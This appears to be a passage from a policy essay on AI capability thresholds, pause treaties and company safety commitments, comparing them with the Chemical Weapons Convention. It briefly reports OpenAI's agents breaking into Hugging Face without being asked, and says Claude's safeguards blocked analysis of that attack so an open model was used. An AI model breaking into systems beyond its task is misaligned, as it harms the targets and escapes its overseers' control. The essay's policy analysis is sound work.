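A good sales record doesn't show that a product is safe. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Lost revenue measures the cost of a limit, but judging the size of the danger requires other evidence.

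Some supporters would accept much larger losses. Campaigners for the conditional treaty want all signatories to stop if anyone finds a red-line capability, whatever the products are worth. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's answer would show how much of his objection rests on rivals who wouldn't stop and how much on the benefits everyone would lose.

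The size of the danger is the weak point in the supporters' case. Amodei admits that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and he describes the botnet as a worry, without a calculation behind it. Suppose that a botnet would cost $500 billion, that it has a one-in-ten chance of happening and that a limit would halve that chance. The limit would be worth

0.1 × 0.5 × 500 = $25 billion.

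That would easily justify safeguards, which might cost OpenAI and Anthropic together about $0.5 billion a quarter, but not a year's delay that cost the world economy a trillion dollars. Only a much larger danger would justify a long halt, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, which is the real concern for many supporters of a halt.

### States without frontier laboratories

A country without a frontier developer has no such models of its own to restrict, but its companies buy them, so signing a capability limit could deprive those companies of coding and defence tools while the decisions are made elsewhere. The American order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 targeted foreign nationals, and when the government began to lift it, US organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

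A government in this position has good reason to worry about defence. Attackers can download open models that are only months behind the leaders, and they ignore terms of service. If vetted access to the strongest models stops at the American border, a hospital in another country will have weaker tools against better attackers. The American Conservative says that Hugging Face had to use GLM, an open model, to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards blocked the work. A country without access to vetted programmes would have the same incentive to rely on open models, including Chinese ones, and so would have little reason to join a treaty that restricted them.

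Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with an American antitrust waiver to make it legal. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe "has nobody to ask" for one. American companies could therefore have permission at home to slow down together and still face legal risk in one of their largest markets.

These countries may also gain the most from a limit that works. A botnet would reach them as easily as it reached the United States, and their own laws can't stop an American or Chinese company from building the model behind it. Unlike states with their own laboratories, they are best served by a treaty that guarantees them both protection and access.

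### Pressure on the thresholds

Companies are also weakening the thresholds, or the commitments attached to them. According to Anterola and colleagues, this happens because a company that adopts a weaker trigger, or one that outsiders can't check, can release models sooner while claiming to meet similar standards, which puts its rivals under pressure to do the same.

All three leading companies acknowledge this dependence. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI judges the "marginal risk" of a release, meaning the risk it adds to what other models already make possible, and on that basis reserves the right to relax safeguards after a competitor releases a comparable system without them. Anthropic replaced its original pledge to pause with one that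 lapses when it no longer has a significant lead.

Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards only after a rival has done so are most likely to take effect in profitable areas, because competitors have the strongest reason to release something there. A company might not have to wait long for a rival to relax its hacking safeguards, but it would probably wait much longer for one to start selling help with nerve agents.

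Anthropic's thresholds have changed roughly as one would expect if money mattered. It kept its two weapons thresholds, made its AI-research pledge depend on its lead over competitors, and dropped hacking. Its earlier policy had listed the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains" as a possible serious risk but said that the right threshold was unclear. The reason may instead be that weapons are easier to define, since most lawful customers have no use for them. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that a company can act without a threshold, though outsiders can't hold it to a judgement it never published.

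A company can also set a capability level far above its current products, which costs it nothing until a model gets close. Even then the company may not halt, as when OpenAI decided to sell GPT-6 Astra.

Schuett and colleagues asked experts who should set thresholds. Of 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that conflicts of interest can affect the process, and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model crosses one, but respondents didn't agree on what should happen next. The questions assumed that thresholds would exist, so the survey can't settle whether they are a good idea.

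AI company leaders accept some outside control but disagree about its form. OpenAI said in June that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-wide standards body, while Elon Musk wants competitors to examine one another's models before release. Musk's plan would give the examiners a strong reason to look for faults, but it would also show them their rivals' next products.

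### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has more than 190 member states, faced a similar overlap because it had to ban weapons without closing the chemical industry. It does this mainly by restricting what chemicals may be used for. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and the treaty forbids its use as a weapon but allows manufacturers to make plastics with it.

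The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules for inspections, partly by how much legitimate industry uses them. The last column below gives the closest AI ability, which is a matter of judgement.

| Schedule | Commercial use | Example | Main rule | Closest AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | A state may hold one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection | Help with known weapons |
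| 2 | Some, but not in large quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Larger producers declare output and accept inspections | Building exploits, research biology |
| 3 | Large quantities | Phosgene | Producers above a higher limit declare output and may face inspections | Finding software flaws |

The schedules put the heaviest restrictions where industry loses the least, and an AI agreement could do the same. The treaty also restricts trade in some scheduled chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gives industries in those countries a reason to want their governments to join.

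The comparison fails partly because chemicals are separate substances, so a state can ban sarin without banning phosgene. A frontier model would belong on all three schedules at once, because the same weights hold every ability. Quantity is also a poorer guide to how a model will be used. An inspector who finds tonnes of a nerve agent can rule out medical research, but a single copy of a model can serve a million programmers or a criminal gang, and copying it costs almost nothing.

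AI also changes much faster than chemical weapons do, so an AI threshold could need revision within months. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first altered its chemical schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, to add the Novichok nerve agents. A limit based on purpose also depends on what a person intends, but one of the fears about AI is that a model will do harm nobody intended, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

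Jackson and colleagues point to another precedent, the rules for "dual-use research of concern" in the life sciences. They call these the most technically mature attempt to use thresholds to govern abilities that could enable mass harm. The rules cover research rather than stocks of a substance, so they are closer to the problem of governing AI models. But they also warn that a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has listed, while industries such as nuclear power can specify most failures in advance.

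### What an agreement could do about the overlap

The agreement that interferes least with commerce would copy the chemical weapons treaty and ban certain uses. Every model would stay on sale, and states would punish people who used one to attack a power grid or make a weapon. But criminals and hostile states already ignore such laws, and a ban on uses would not restrain an AI agent that misbehaves by itself. The ban would need support from classifiers, which stop some harmful requests before legal enforcement is needed.

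Tiered access would let vetted users keep the full ability. Governments have already imposed it. According to Fortune, American officials decided that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that led to restrictions on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. The main question for an international version is who vets users. If the developer's home government decides, other countries depend on its goodwill. If each member vets its own users, one careless or dishonest government can give attackers the unrestricted model. A sensible compromise would let each country nominate users and a joint body revoke access after misuse.

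An agreement could also state how much ordinary commerce it may disturb. Governments could require a review whenever safeguards interrupt more than 1% of customers' sessions. The narrow weapons classifiers that refused 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic would easily stay within that limit. Fable 5 might have exceeded it at launch, since Anthropic reported only that fewer than 5% of sessions switched to a weaker model. The limit should count spending as well as sessions, because safeguards mostly flag long coding jobs. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the disturbance, so someone else would have to measure it.

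Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for American law that accompanied Amodei's June essay, gives an example of how to limit a law's scope. Under the framework, a federal law would override state laws only on the specific safety functions the federal law covers, and would leave issues such as child safety to the states. A treaty with a similar limit would reassure governments that they weren't handing over AI policy in general. It wouldn't protect them from the cost of a halt, because the halt would fall within the treaty's scope.

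Governments could revise the limit periodically to keep up with the speed of change, but they would have to decide in advance what happens when they can't agree. If the old limit stays in force, it covers more products every month, and a member with a weak AI industry can hold back the others by refusing to negotiate. If the limit lapses, any member can escape it by blocking the talks. It might be better for safeguards to continue by default and for halts to expire unless members renew them, because safeguards cost little compared with halts.

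Members with strong developers could win over countries without laboratories by promising them shared access to defensive tools. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention make a related promise to help one another protect against chemical attack. The developer could keep the model's weights and sell or lend a service that scans and repairs a hospital's software, as Claude Security does. This would avoid most of the theft risk of giving copies of the model to many governments. But the developer's own government could cut off the service during a crisis, so the agreement would need a penalty for breaking the promise.

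None of these options deals with AI research inside the companies. Noahpinion, an economics blog, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate, and Amodei's November essay proposes a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a blunter option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, a government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones.

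This would leave every existing product on sale, and customers might even get faster service. The loss would fall on future products, including better defences. The rule would also have to count only the computing that outside customers use, because a company's own researchers also run finished models when they ask an agent to design the next one.

Outsiders would have to check all this, and early experience isn't encouraging. thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but without an employee's full access, because they have intellectual property to protect. The companies would probably be even more reluctant to admit inspectors from a foreign government.
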